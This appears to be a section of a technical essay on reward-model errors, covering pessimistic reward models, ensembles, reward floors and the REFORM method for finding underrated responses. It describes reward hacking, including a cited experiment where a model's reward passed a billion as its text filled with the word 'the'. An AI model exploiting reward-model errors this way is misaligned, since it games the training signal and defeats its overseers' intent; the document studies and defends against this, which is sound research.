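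A pessimistic reward model deliberately gives low scores to responses whose quality is uncertain. Xu and colleagues create one by drawing a batch of responses (64 in most experiments), picking the one the reward model scores highest, and lowering its score relative to a reference response. A second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with human preferences. With this reward model, PPO without a KL penalty won 40.8% of comparisons against human summaries, up from 7.2% with an ordinary reward model. The evidence comes from one-billion-parameter models on summarisation and film reviews.

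This pessimistic correction is counterproductive for a contrastive policy because it lowers scores to fix overestimates, and $\pi^-$ puts too much weight on responses whose scores are too low. If the correction lowers the score of an unfamiliar but harmless response from 0 to −4, the response's weight under $\pi^-$ at $\beta = 5$ grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

The opposite method, which would train an optimistic reward model, would pick the lowest-scoring response in each batch and raise its score unless the preference data supported the low score. Xu and colleagues did not test this. An optimistic model would overlook unfamiliar kinds of harmful responses, which a pessimistic one might catch. Developers who want to find new failures may prefer to collect candidates with a pessimistic model and check them independently before suppressing them.

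Ensembles, which combine several reward models, raise the same question of direction. Suppose three models score a refusal −6, −1 and 0, and a threat −6, −6 and −5. Taking the lowest score treats the two as equally bad, while taking the highest gives 0 and −5, so $\pi^-$ favours the threat, which all three models score low. The ten models that Christian and colleagues examined differed considerably, even within the same developer, so a low score from all of them would be stronger evidence that an output is undesired than a low score from one. But combining models can't remove a bias they share. Earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model, but don't eliminate it.

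A floor on the reward limits the damage from any single absurd score. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model without such a limit, using an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the model wrote "the". Its reward eventually passed a billion while its text filled up with that word, even though they adjusted the KL penalty to keep the model near a target divergence. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this, but warn that clipping can introduce errors of its own when extreme outcomes matter. For $\pi^-$, a floor makes every answer below it count as equally bad, so a catastrophic answer gets no more weight than a rude one with the same base probability.

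### Reading samples from π⁻

Because $\pi^-$ produces low-scoring responses, its samples also include good responses that the reward model underrates. Reading the samples before training on them can catch these mistakes, such as low scores for correct refusals, harmless nonsense and neutral mentions of minorities. Finding the same mistakes in ordinary samples would take much longer.

Pathmanathan and Huang built a repair method, REFORM, on this idea. They start from a model trained to give preferred responses. At each step they choose a token that lowers the reward from among the model's most likely next tokens, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. If the finished response scores below the rejected response from the original pair, they treat the low score as an error and add the corrected comparison to the training data.

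Two large language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the responses were of the preferred kind. REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known attributes of the preference data. The researchers generated variants of only the most influential 5% of training pairs, and retraining on the corrected comparisons made the reward model more robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They suggest having people relabel the examples to improve the method, but did not do so themselves.

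When the base model is well-behaved, a low-scoring response is more likely to be a scoring error. Samples from a contrastive policy built from that model include both wrongly scored responses and real failures, so people have to sort them. The share they judge harmless estimates how much of the suppression would be misdirected.

Sampling from $\pi^-$ can't uncover harmful responses that score well. REFORM finds those by steering a model trained on reversed preferences towards high reward. Running both searches would let developers correct errors in the reward model's low and high scores before they use it to decide what a language model should avoid.
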